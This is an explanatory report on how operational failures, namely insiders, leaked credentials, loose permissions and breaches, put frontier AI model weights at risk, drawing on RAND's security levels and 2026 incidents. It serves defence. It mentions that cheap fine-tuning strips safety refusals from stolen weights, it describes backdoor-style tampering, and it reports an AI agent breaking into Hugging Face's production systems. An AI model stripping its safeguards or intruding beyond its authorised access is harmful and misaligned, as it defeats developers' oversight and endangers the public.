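# Operational failures that put frontier AI model weights at risk

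## What are model weights, and what counts as an operational failure in protecting them?

Model weights are the numbers inside a neural network that a training program adjusts until the network performs well. Each weight sets how strongly one part of the network influences another. When a user types a question, a language model converts the text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word. Once training ends, the weights stop changing, and the developer saves them as files. Anyone with those files and suitable hardware and software can run the model.

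The weights of a frontier model, one at least as capable as the best of its time, take up a lot of storage. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose study of weight security supplied the scale that much of the field now uses, put the files in the terabytes. (A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes.) Training, which produces the weights, is expensive. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

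### Why a stolen copy runs free, and stays free

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two other things, the computing power to run the model and its architecture, which is the plan of how the layers fit together. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many staff need to know it, an engineer can memorize it, and someone with the weights might work it out from their structure. A thief's need for the architecture is one reason source code thefts matter to this subject even when no weights are taken.

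The developer's safeguards offer little help once someone steals a copy of the weights. Request filters, abuse monitoring and account closures work only on the developer's own systems. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. A stolen copy keeps this training, but the thief can train the model further. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes how cheap methods of further training remove refusals while leaving the model's abilities intact, and researchers at that time had no safety training that reliably withstood them. The same paper also argues that, whatever methods existed in 2024, a safeguard in the weights has to withstand every method anyone later invents, because the thief keeps the file indefinitely and the developer cannot update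 it.

Nobody can recall stolen weights. A developer can replace a stolen credential, meaning a password, key, token or anything else that grants access. OpenAI replaced its affected security certificates after a breach in May 2026, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026). But a stolen copy of the weights still works as well as before, even if the developer shuts down its own service or trains a better model.

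### Where the weights go inside a developer

People and programs have to work with model weights from the first day of training, so the weights aren't kept in one secure place. This makes them much harder to protect.

Model weights are first produced in the training cluster. A frontier model is too big for a single chip, so the training program spreads the weights over thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates. Each machine must read its share of the weights and write new values. The engineers who start the run, watch it and restart it after faults need control of the job, and whoever administers the cluster (sometimes a cloud provider's staff) controls the underlying machines. Much of the routine access is by schedulers and storage programs, which log in through service accounts that no person uses directly.

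Hardware fails during long training runs, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. These copies accumulate, and one from near the end of a run may be worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model. The training job needs to write to checkpoint storage, while the recovery program and whoever picks the checkpoint to carry forward need to read from it. Under the rule of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs, few others would have access. An inventory of the weights should also include backups and replicas, since a forgotten copy is as useful to a thief as the original. RAND treats gathering all copies onto a small number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls.

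Fine-tuning is the further training that shapes a raw model into a product. Researchers load a checkpoint, train it on new data, save the result, and repeat the process with a different recipe. Each experiment can leave another near-complete copy of the weights, and the people running these experiments are more numerous and less predictable than the team behind a single training run. They need permission to start training jobs on the weights, which is narrower than permission to download them.

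Evaluators next measure what the model can do and whether it behaves safely, often in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. Most of their tests need only the model's answers. Studying its internal computations requires more than that, but a tool can return selected measurements without giving evaluators the weight file.

Finally, the developer copies the weights to the servers that answer users. These servers must stay online around the clock, and there must be enough of them to meet demand. Users need only the output, and few employees have any reason to touch the files at this stage, but the serving software reads them all day. RAND divides the environments slightly differently, into training, research on trained models, internal use, public service, and "on-premises" deployment, in which the files leave the developer's buildings and a separate organisation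 runs the model on its own machines. RAND does not list storage and evaluation separately.

A developer can encrypt the weights on disk and on the network, and RAND calls for both, but the server has to obtain the key and decrypt them before it can run the model, because a chip computes with the actual numbers. An intruder who controls the server at that point has bypassed the encryption. Confidential computing reduces this risk by having the processor keep the decrypted data in a sealed region that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next step to take, though in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology not ready for production. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* still called for stronger protection built into hardware, and ranked defence of the weights against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems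 in AI security.

Most of the work described above, however, requires only the ability to use the weights, not to copy them. RAND relies heavily on this distinction in recommending that authorised staff reach the weights through narrow software interfaces that return results and make the file hard to extract.

The large size of the weights also helps protect them. Transferring two terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If the developer imposes an egress limit (a cap on how fast data can leave a protected network) of one megabyte per second, the same transfer takes about 23 days, which gives someone a fair chance of noticing. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive to legitimate work.

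### Theft, leak and tampering

Theft means that someone takes a copy of the weights without permission. The original stays where it was, which will matter when interpreting the public record. A leak means that a copy reaches people who aren't allowed to hold it, through carelessness or because someone with legitimate access passed it on. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. The weights themselves got out in both cases. Theft and leaks can leave the developer in the same position, but they call for different precautions because an authorised recipient is already past the access controls that would stop an intruder.

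An attacker can tamper with weights without taking a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as secretly interfering with a system's development to influence its behaviour, for example by inserting hidden code that gives someone unauthorised control. For weights, this means altering the numbers, or altering the data and programs that produce them. The attacker needs write access, rather than the read access that theft requires. Comparing the file against a trusted fingerprint might reveal the change, but a cap on outgoing data won't. A developer can recover if it notices the tampering in time and still has a clean checkpoint. In July 2026 an AI agent, a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models. *Hugging Face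 confirms data breach by AI agent* (The Indian Express) reported that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models. Anyone may download those models, so theft mattered little, but the breach raised a serious question about whether the files were still what their makers had uploaded.

Distillation, in which someone sends a model many questions through its ordinary service and trains a different model on the answers, is often confused with weight theft. A main finding of a joint report on Chinese AI (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models this way. Distillation produces an imitation of the model without copying its weights. RAND includes it among the ways of attacking weights because its scope covers "mimicry" as well as copying. The narrower usage works better for a question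 about operations, because distillation abuses a service that is running as intended, and fixing a storage permission would not stop it.

### The fault and the attack

An operational failure is a fault in people's actions, an internal process or a system's set-up that weakens the protection of model weights, whether or not an attacker uses it. Operational risk taxonomies sort such faults by source, such as people, processes, systems and external events.

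In a hypothetical case, an engineer copies a checkpoint to a shared folder so that a colleague can look into a bug. Every staff account can read the folder. The bug gets fixed, but nobody deletes the copy. Five weeks later, an outsider logs in with a contractor's stolen password, finds the folder and starts downloading the checkpoint.

The attack began with the stolen password, but the operational failure began five weeks earlier and would have been a failure even without an attack. Someone made an uncontrolled copy, no process existed for deleting it, and the folder's settings were too permissive. Several safeguards could have helped without anyone knowing who the attacker was. An automatic expiry date on temporary copies would have ended the exposure within days, a regular inventory of every copy on the network would have found this one, and an alarm on large transfers might have stopped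 the download partway.

RAND's catalogue blurs this distinction because it is organised around what an attacker could do. Its 38 "attack vectors", in nine categories, include "incorrect configuration" and additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, both of which are conditions that a developer creates. They also include zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. An intruder with a zero-day can break into a system whose owner has made no operational mistake, although how far they get afterwards usually depends on what the first machine was allowed to access.

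A failure can also affect the weights only indirectly. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story from November 2026, describes staff complaints that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. If the complaints are accurate, the failure exposed architecture and methods. OpenAI maintains that its shared code repository does not contain the weights, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026). Neither article reports that anyone took the weights.

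### RAND's five security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind an operation, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 should also meet the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who that includes | Measures that first appear there |
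|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyists; experienced hackers firing at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Skilled individuals; capable groups on low-priority targets | Weights on servers only; monitoring of copies across the network |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by more than one person; interfaces that resist copying |
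| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | The handful of operations such a state cares about most | Weights on a fully isolated network, except in production use |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for a study of operations. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. An insider is anyone with legitimate access, including contractors and partners' staff. A developer could fully meet SL2 and still have little protection from its own employees, or from an outsider using an employee's login. From SL3 upwards, RAND also calls for independent layers of defence (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight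 at SL5) so that one mistake does not expose everything.

The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker. It generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest level whose corresponding attackers scored above 1. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. Reflecting this disagreement, RAND says that SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart their attackers, but that one could "plausibly" claim this for SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for anyone.

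RAND's security levels cover only the theft of weights. RAND set the integrity of models outside its scope, so a high level doesn't show that a model is protected against tampering. Because a level estimates how hard the weights would be to steal, it also doesn't show whether anyone has stolen them. In December 2026, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report that placed the two companies at or just below SL3, but it reported no theft.

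### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and limited news searches up to early December 2026 found none either. Many breaches became public that year, but they involved other things. In the May attacks, a group calling itself TeamPCP offered nearly 450 of Mistral's code repositories for $25,000, and intruders reached two OpenAI employees' systems and took credentials for some code repositories. CNews mentions no weights in either case. The Mistral data came to about five gigabytes, far too little to hold a frontier model of the size RAND describes, and Mistral said the attackers had not touched its core repositories or research environments.

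This offers little reassurance. TeamPCP became visible because it wanted a buyer. A state that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer may not notice the theft because the original stays in place. RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain in a network for years before being discovered. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Counting known cases therefore underestimates the threat from the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

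To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that a quiet theft had occurred, and a one in ten chance that the public would learn of such a theft. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate only to about 18 per cent. If the public had a nine in ten chance of learning of it, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 2 per cent. The lack of public reports is therefore decent evidence that nobody has stolen frontier weights and then published or openly sold them, since people would probably have noticed, but it is almost no evidence against quiet theft.

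Developers know more than the public does about attempts to steal their model weights. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China and the representative for Silicon Valley, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper describes the letters in the Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Khanna requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to model weights, and an account of the companies' defences. He argued that a theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Full answers would reveal thefts and attempts that developers have detected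 but not disclosed, though not those they have failed to detect.

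## How do a developer's own staff put the weights at risk?

Insiders, unlike outside attackers, already have access to a developer's systems. A researcher who fine-tunes models opens checkpoints as part of the job, and a contractor or a partner's engineer may do the same. Any of them could expose or damage the weights deliberately, by mistake, or by failing to do something because they lacked the skill, guidance or time. The public evidence is mostly about deliberate acts, because those are what prosecutors bring charges over, and a mistake such as saving a checkpoint in the wrong folder doesn't lead to an indictment. Much of what outsiders can learn about mistakes and omissions comes from incidental details in those prosecutions.

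### Honest mistakes

Employees expose the weights most directly when they misplace a copy, such as by saving a checkpoint on a laptop or leaving it in a shared folder. Other mistakes only help an attacker. An employee might read out a login code to a caller who claims to work in technical support, approve a colleague's request without reading it, or mention in a company-wide channel where the latest checkpoints are.

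Staff can also alter the weights by mistake. If an engineer overwrites a good checkpoint with a faulty one, the developer needs, much as it would after tampering, a clean backup that the engineer's account could not overwrite.

Fairly simple safeguards work against honest mistakes because the people making them aren't trying to hide what they're doing. A storage tool can block checkpoints from being written outside approved locations, or show a warning before an unusual transfer. The developer also needs staff to report their mistakes. An engineer who expects to be fired over a misplaced copy has a reason to delete it quietly, and then nobody checks whether anyone downloaded it before it was deleted.

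### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. Most of the detail comes from the prosecution's allegations in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). A jury later convicted Ding, but its verdict does not confirm every allegation.

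Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, Ding uploaded confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the machines and network hardware around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would help a rival build the infrastructure to train or run a large model. Weights were not involved, since all seven categories of trade secret in the indictment concern hardware and the software that manages it. It is unclear whether Ding could have accessed any weights. Google had authorised him to see confidential information about the data centres and the AI models they supported, but prosecutors did not allege that this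 included weight files.

Google had several safeguards that could have caught Ding. It monitored and logged certain data transfers, including uploads to services such as Google Drive. It compared where employees badged in with where their accounts logged on, and alerted the security team to mismatches. It restricted network access for staff travelling to China. Ding had also signed an agreement not to take on competing work.

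The transfer monitoring failed for almost a year. Prosecutors say that Ding changed the format of the documents before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A rule against any upload from a work machine to a personal account would not have depended on recognising the documents. The ban on competing work failed because it relied on Ding to report himself. He did not tell Google that the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, had emailed him about a job as chief technology officer less than a month after the first upload, or that by May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai. The badge records were also wrong. On three days in December 2023, while Ding was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office at his request. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies this employee as one of Ding's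 former interns.

Google noticed when Ding uploaded more files from China on 2 December 2023. When an investigator questioned him on 8 December, Ding said he had wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. Google did not suspend his access, lock his laptop or search his network history until it learned, three weeks later, that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his Shanghai company. The network history contained the record of his earlier uploads, which had begun more than 19 months before.

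During those three weeks, after signing the statement, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. He did this less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2026 press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. If Google had searched his network history on 8 December, it would have found the uploads before he made this second copy. Google also did not suspend his access when he resigned. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

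In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. His lawyers noted in a motion, quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), that the jury had found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproven. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. By mid-October Ding was appealing, and the State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned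 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet it went on for nearly a year, and Google took almost eight more months to discover it. A trained spy would presumably do better. But Ding stole text, and weights are far larger. Even at a generous 100 kilobytes a page, 14,000 pages come to 1.4 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of a two-terabyte weight file. Moving weights out the same way would create far more traffic to notice. Ding's case is therefore better evidence of how a company handles a suspicious employee than of how easily an employee could steal a model.

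### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who worked as an engineer on OpenAI's product team, and the company fired him the same day. Prosecutors charged him with using an electronic device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

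Investigators believe he planted the device around 28 September, according to the National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Surveillance footage allegedly shows him near the room several times and, on 5 October, inside it checking behind the television, although he was not authorised to enter. Later that day, security staff allegedly found a similar device in a bag he had left unattended.

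Prosecutors also allege that he used an OpenAI tool meant for employees in his planning. A court filing described by The Indian Express alleges that he used the AI tool to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to identify the OpenAI officials most likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was allegedly in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture.

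Employees could always look for such things by hand, but a tool that searches everything at once makes loose permissions more dangerous because they no longer need to know where to look. A developer can limit the tool to documents each user needs for their work, and can flag questions that don't fit the user's job, such as a product engineer asking about executives' travel. Public accounts of the case mention his searches as evidence that investigators gathered, not as what first raised suspicion.

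OpenAI said it had no indications "at this time" that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This is the company's own early account, and it leaves open whether he could have reached them. A microphone can pick up research methods or the names of the people who control access, though not the weights themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that a person can pass on some of the know-how behind AI systems in a short conversation.

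Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, told The National (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, 2026) that the allegations seemed wholly out of character, and stressed that prosecutors had not accused his client of stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent. As of mid-October, authorities had not publicly established that any recording reached a foreign government or that the Saudi government was involved. The court had set a detention hearing for 19 October. The Indian Express's November report mentions no plea, trial or verdict.

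### Recruited staff and false hires

Deliberate insiders act for different reasons, and this affects how a developer might spot them. Ding seems to have acted for his own gain. Chhabria found that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Other insiders act from a grievance or a principle, or because someone is threatening their family.

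A state can also pay someone whose job already gives them access. In 2019 American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with using their access to pass on private details of users who had criticised the Saudi government, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Twitter Employees Charged With Helping Saudis Spy on Critics*. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, had allegedly received $300,000 and a watch worth at least $20,000. In December 2022 a judge refused to acquit him or grant him a new trial, according to the *Appendix* (2025) filed with the Supreme Court in his case. The case did not involve model weights, but the cash and the watch together come to less than half of one per cent of the $78 million usually given as the cost of training GPT-4.

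An attacker can also apply for a job. North Korean workers have taken remote technology jobs at American companies under stolen identities, and American courts have convicted people who helped them. Those cases concerned wages and identity fraud rather than model weights, but a company that hires an impostor gives them a real login and often a laptop. A background check on a stolen identity may come back clean, because the real owner of the name has done nothing wrong. The employer has to establish that a new hire is the person in the documents, for example by meeting them in person before granting any access.

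In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) analyse the insider threat in terms of means, motive and opportunity. They argue that a developer's internal models give insiders more means, because staff may be able to use versions without the public safety filters, weeks or months before the public gets anything comparable. They want developers to tell regulators how they vet staff, how many security violations they record and how many people have each level of access. They recommend doing this in confidence, because a malicious insider could use the information as a guide. Their framework suits deliberate insiders, but it would miss an engineer who misplaces a checkpoint, because that engineer has no motive.

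### When nobody acts

Staff can also put the weights at risk by doing nothing. A new member of the infrastructure team may not understand how storage permissions work and leave them as they are. A duty engineer may receive an alert about a large transfer and not know whether it is normal. Such inaction can be enough to lose the weights, because a whole weight file can leave the network within hours, before anyone reads the alert the next morning.

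Staff need clear guidance on what to protect, and Ding's lawyers argued that Google's was poor. According to Bloomberg Government, they told the jury that over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that the company's confidentiality labels were incoherent. Prosecutors said Google had restricted the trade secrets to people whose jobs required them. In convicting Ding, the jury accepted that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect at least some of the documents. That is a legal test for trade secrets, and frontier weights need much stronger protection.

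Google's response on 8 December 2023 also looks like a failure to act. The company had caught an employee uploading files from China, accepted his signed statement that he had deleted them, and apparently did not check what else he had uploaded. The indictment does not explain why. The investigator may have had too many cases, had no instruction to search further, or found the story plausible. A written rule requiring a search of an employee's past two years of uploads after any confirmed upload to a personal account would have removed the need for judgement.

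A shortage of time is easier to see at OpenAI, where staff had complained about security for years. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in a report carried by The Indian Express. If that is right, a lot of security work had been left undone.

### Which safeguards help with which failures

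No single measure covers all of this, and a measure that stops a thief can make omissions more likely.

| Safeguard | Honest mistakes | Deliberate acts | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting: checking identity, record, finances and outside ties | Little effect | Screens out some impostors and people under obvious pressure | Little effect |
| Separation of duties: splitting a sensitive task, sometimes with multi-party approval | A second person may spot the error | The insider needs an accomplice or a careless colleague | Each person may assume that the other has checked |
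| Compartments: giving staff access only to their own projects | Less for anyone to misplace | Less for anyone to take | Fewer people are placed to notice a problem |
| Monitoring: recording and reviewing access and transfers | Early warning | Detection, and some deterrence | No help unless somebody has time to respond |
| Offboarding: removing a leaver's access, recovering devices, reviewing recent activity | Closes forgotten accounts | Can reveal copying before departure | A checklist shows which steps are still open |

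Separation of duties depends on people being willing to refuse each other's requests. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge had no known part in the theft, and probably saw it as a small favour to someone more senior. The same person might have approved a data export just as readily. An approver should come from outside the requester's chain of command and should have to record a reason.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization as the central principle for protecting know-how, and their framework introduces formal compartments at the third of its five levels. Weights are easier to compartmentalize because they are files, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A developer can let a thousand researchers discuss a training method and still allow only a handful of them to copy the resulting weights.

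Offboarding should begin when someone gives notice, or sooner if there is cause for concern. When Ding resigned, Google had known for more than two weeks that he had sent files to a personal account. A routine review of every departing engineer's transfers would have found the other thousand or so documents even if no one had heard about the conference in Beijing.

### Should developers vet staff as governments do?

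Investigators check the identity, finances, criminal record and foreign contacts of people who need access to government secrets, and they repeat the checks over the years. The case for similar vetting at frontier developers is that attackers may include intelligence agencies, which can spend years cultivating one employee. RAND's upper security levels assume such attackers. A private company can confirm a degree and call a former manager, but it can't check a name against classified reports of recruitment attempts. *AI Security Priorities* therefore lists vetting for sensitive AI access among the tasks that need cooperation between companies and government, although the experts consulted did not rate it among the ten most important areas.

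The known cases give this argument mixed support. A check when Google hired Ding in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since the first contact with Rongshu described by prosecutors came three years later. Repeated checks would have had a better chance. In April 2023, while Ding still worked for Google, Rongshu's chief executive was telling investors that Ding was his chief technology officer. Alfozan allegedly had regular contact with a foreign royal who was offering a job. Periodic reviews cover that kind of contact, and one could have revealed it if Alfozan had answered honestly.

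Vetting also requires judging people's intentions, which is difficult even with far better evidence than a vetting officer has. Federal investigators seized Ding's devices, yet prosecutors could not prove in an 11-day trial that he meant to help the Chinese government when he uploaded the files. A vetting officer needs much less than proof beyond reasonable doubt, but some people who pass vetting still leak secrets later. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, who were behind two of the largest leaks of American intelligence in recent times, both held top-secret clearances.

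Hiring would suffer most, because American clearances normally require citizenship and AI developers recruit from all over the world. Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal. Ding and Alfozan are both foreign nationals, but Abouammo was an American citizen, and almost no foreign staff steal anything. Pernik objected to the attention paid to his client's origins, saying, "Where someone was born is not evidence of anything". A developer that used nationality as a proxy for risk would lose good researchers, might break discrimination law, and would do little about the risk from a citizen with debts.

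Vetting also intrudes on the private lives of employees and their families. Clearance investigators routinely ask about money, relatives and friends abroad, and some people would rather work elsewhere than answer. Employers can't search as widely as criminal investigators, whose inquiry into Alfozan extended to a chatbot account associated with his spouse.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep their research cultures fairly open internally, partly to attract staff and partly because they expect open discussion to produce breakthroughs. Few researchers would choose to work under the restrictions that might be needed to protect know-how from highly capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these could include isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication, some of which might take years and government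 help to arrange.

Most of these drawbacks shrink if the developer vets only the people who could copy the weights. Suppose that five of a company's 5,000 employees would steal the weights if they could, and that a check correctly flags four of them but also flags one in twenty of everyone else. The company would then suspect about 250 innocent people along with the four would-be thieves. If only 100 employees can copy the weights and the company checks only them, it would wrongly flag about five, few enough to investigate each case properly. The other 4,900 can keep their open discussions and their privacy, as long as the company's systems actually prevent them from copying the files.

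## How do keys, tokens and accounts fail?

A storage system releases a checkpoint to anyone who presents a valid credential, so someone who steals a researcher's credential gets the same access as the researcher. Vetting staff doesn't prevent this, because the thief logs in as someone who has already been vetted.

A password is a secret that a person types. A key is a long random string that a program presents instead. A token is a similar string that a login system issues after someone has proved who they are, usually with a time limit and a list of permissions. While the token lasts, the person has an open session and doesn't need to log in again, so a thief who copies the token doesn't need the password.

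### From issue to withdrawal

Administrators often issue credentials that grant too much access. An engineer may need one folder of checkpoints, but the administrator grants access to the whole storage account because working out a narrower permission takes an afternoon and might break the job. Excess access is rarely corrected because it doesn't stop anyone from working. In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers shared some files through a public link whose token let visitors read and change files across an entire storage account. Wiz, a security company, found the link and made the problem public in 2023. The account held staff backups and models meant for public release, so the danger to the weights was tampering more than theft.

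The safe place to store a credential is a vault, a program that keeps secrets and releases them only to approved users and software. Under pressure, people paste keys into code, chat messages and support tickets instead. If a key has been saved in code, its owner has to cancel it, because deleting it still leaves a copy in the repository's old versions. Scanners that look for strings resembling keys can block many of these mistakes before the code is saved. Keys for xAI's models became public in 2025. Such keys let a stranger send questions to a model, which is a serious leak but does not give them the weights.

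In daily use, the typical failure is a shared service account. One team creates an account for its backup program, and other teams borrow it for a scheduler and an evaluation tool. The account collects the permissions that all three need. If it reads a checkpoint at 3 a.m., the log shows the account's name but not which program was responsible, or whether it was an intruder. Giving each program its own account fixes this, and makes it possible to cancel one key without stopping the others. (AI agents now hold credentials too, and they bring problems of their own.)

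A shared account also makes it harder to rotate keys, that is, to replace them at regular intervals so that stolen copies stop working. Engineers put off rotation when they don't know what depends on a key, since a mistake could halt a training run. A key with no expiry date may still work years after it leaked. An automatic expiry date limits how long a leaked key works, even if the developer never discovers the leak.

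The last step in managing access is withdrawing it when someone no longer needs it. Resignations prompt a checklist for this, but when a researcher moves from pre-training to a product team, the old permissions often stay in place while new ones accumulate. After a few moves, a long-serving employee may be able to open almost everything. Developers can make access to the weights expire every few months unless the person's current manager renews it.

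One of these failures can lead to another, as happened at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, Cursor had issued a key to Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, and Fireworks exposed it. The key gave read-only access to storage that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks, so the attacker could copy the contents but not change them. The contents included records of coding sessions, some of which contained other people's credentials. The attacker used these credentials to get into Cursor's business software, which held more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.

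On 29 October 2026 the attacker used a stolen internal credential to publish a tampered build of an Anthropic coding extension on Cursor's marketplace. The build stayed there for about 11 hours, reached at most 5,000 users, and tried to install a back door on their machines. The report mentions no model weights, but the incident matters for them because a correctly limited key to a read-only store still led to write access elsewhere. To prevent this, Cursor would have had to remove credentials from the session records before sharing them, or make sure the credentials had expired.

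### Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI got into several OpenAI employees' accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and through them reached the company's private code. They announced this on 18 September, and Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* gives their account. The researchers first took control of the server for OpenAI's public discussion forum through an outdated image-handling component in the outside software it ran on. They then exploited a flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets one login open many services, which had not properly separated forum logins from logins to OpenAI's other products.

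As proof, the researchers opened a pull request, a proposed code change that awaits approval. They say they stopped there and neither studied nor downloaded the code. Tom's Hardware reports that the hijacked account was also linked to email and to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the pull request shows access only to the code. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) attributes the claim about the repository to Hacktron itself.

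OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had fixed the flaws, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026). It fixed them within 14 hours of the report and paid a $6,500 bounty, which suggests the break-in was real. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also told Reuters it had taken steps to minimise the risk of similar attacks.

Nobody claims that the researchers reached any weights, and OpenAI says it does not keep weights in the repository they entered. No public information shows whether the hijacked accounts could have led to weight storage by another route. Fourteen hours is a quick repair, but a thief with a fast connection could move two terabytes in about a third of that time. Even a fast repair may come too late to protect weights, so the developer has to block the transfer itself.

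Several ordinary safeguards could have interrupted the attack. Up-to-date forum software would have blocked the intruders' way in. A separate login system for the forum would have confined them to a site full of public posts. OpenAI could also have required a fresh login with a physical device before a Codex account could access internal code.

InfoCity reports that the $6,500 bounty covered only the login flaw, because the forum was formally out of scope. This was also a gap in the bounty programme, since the forum shared a login system with important systems and researchers who kept strictly to the scope would have had little reason to look there. Companies have reasons to exclude outside software, including that they can't always authorise tests of someone else's product, but a better scope would include every system that can issue or accept an employee's login.

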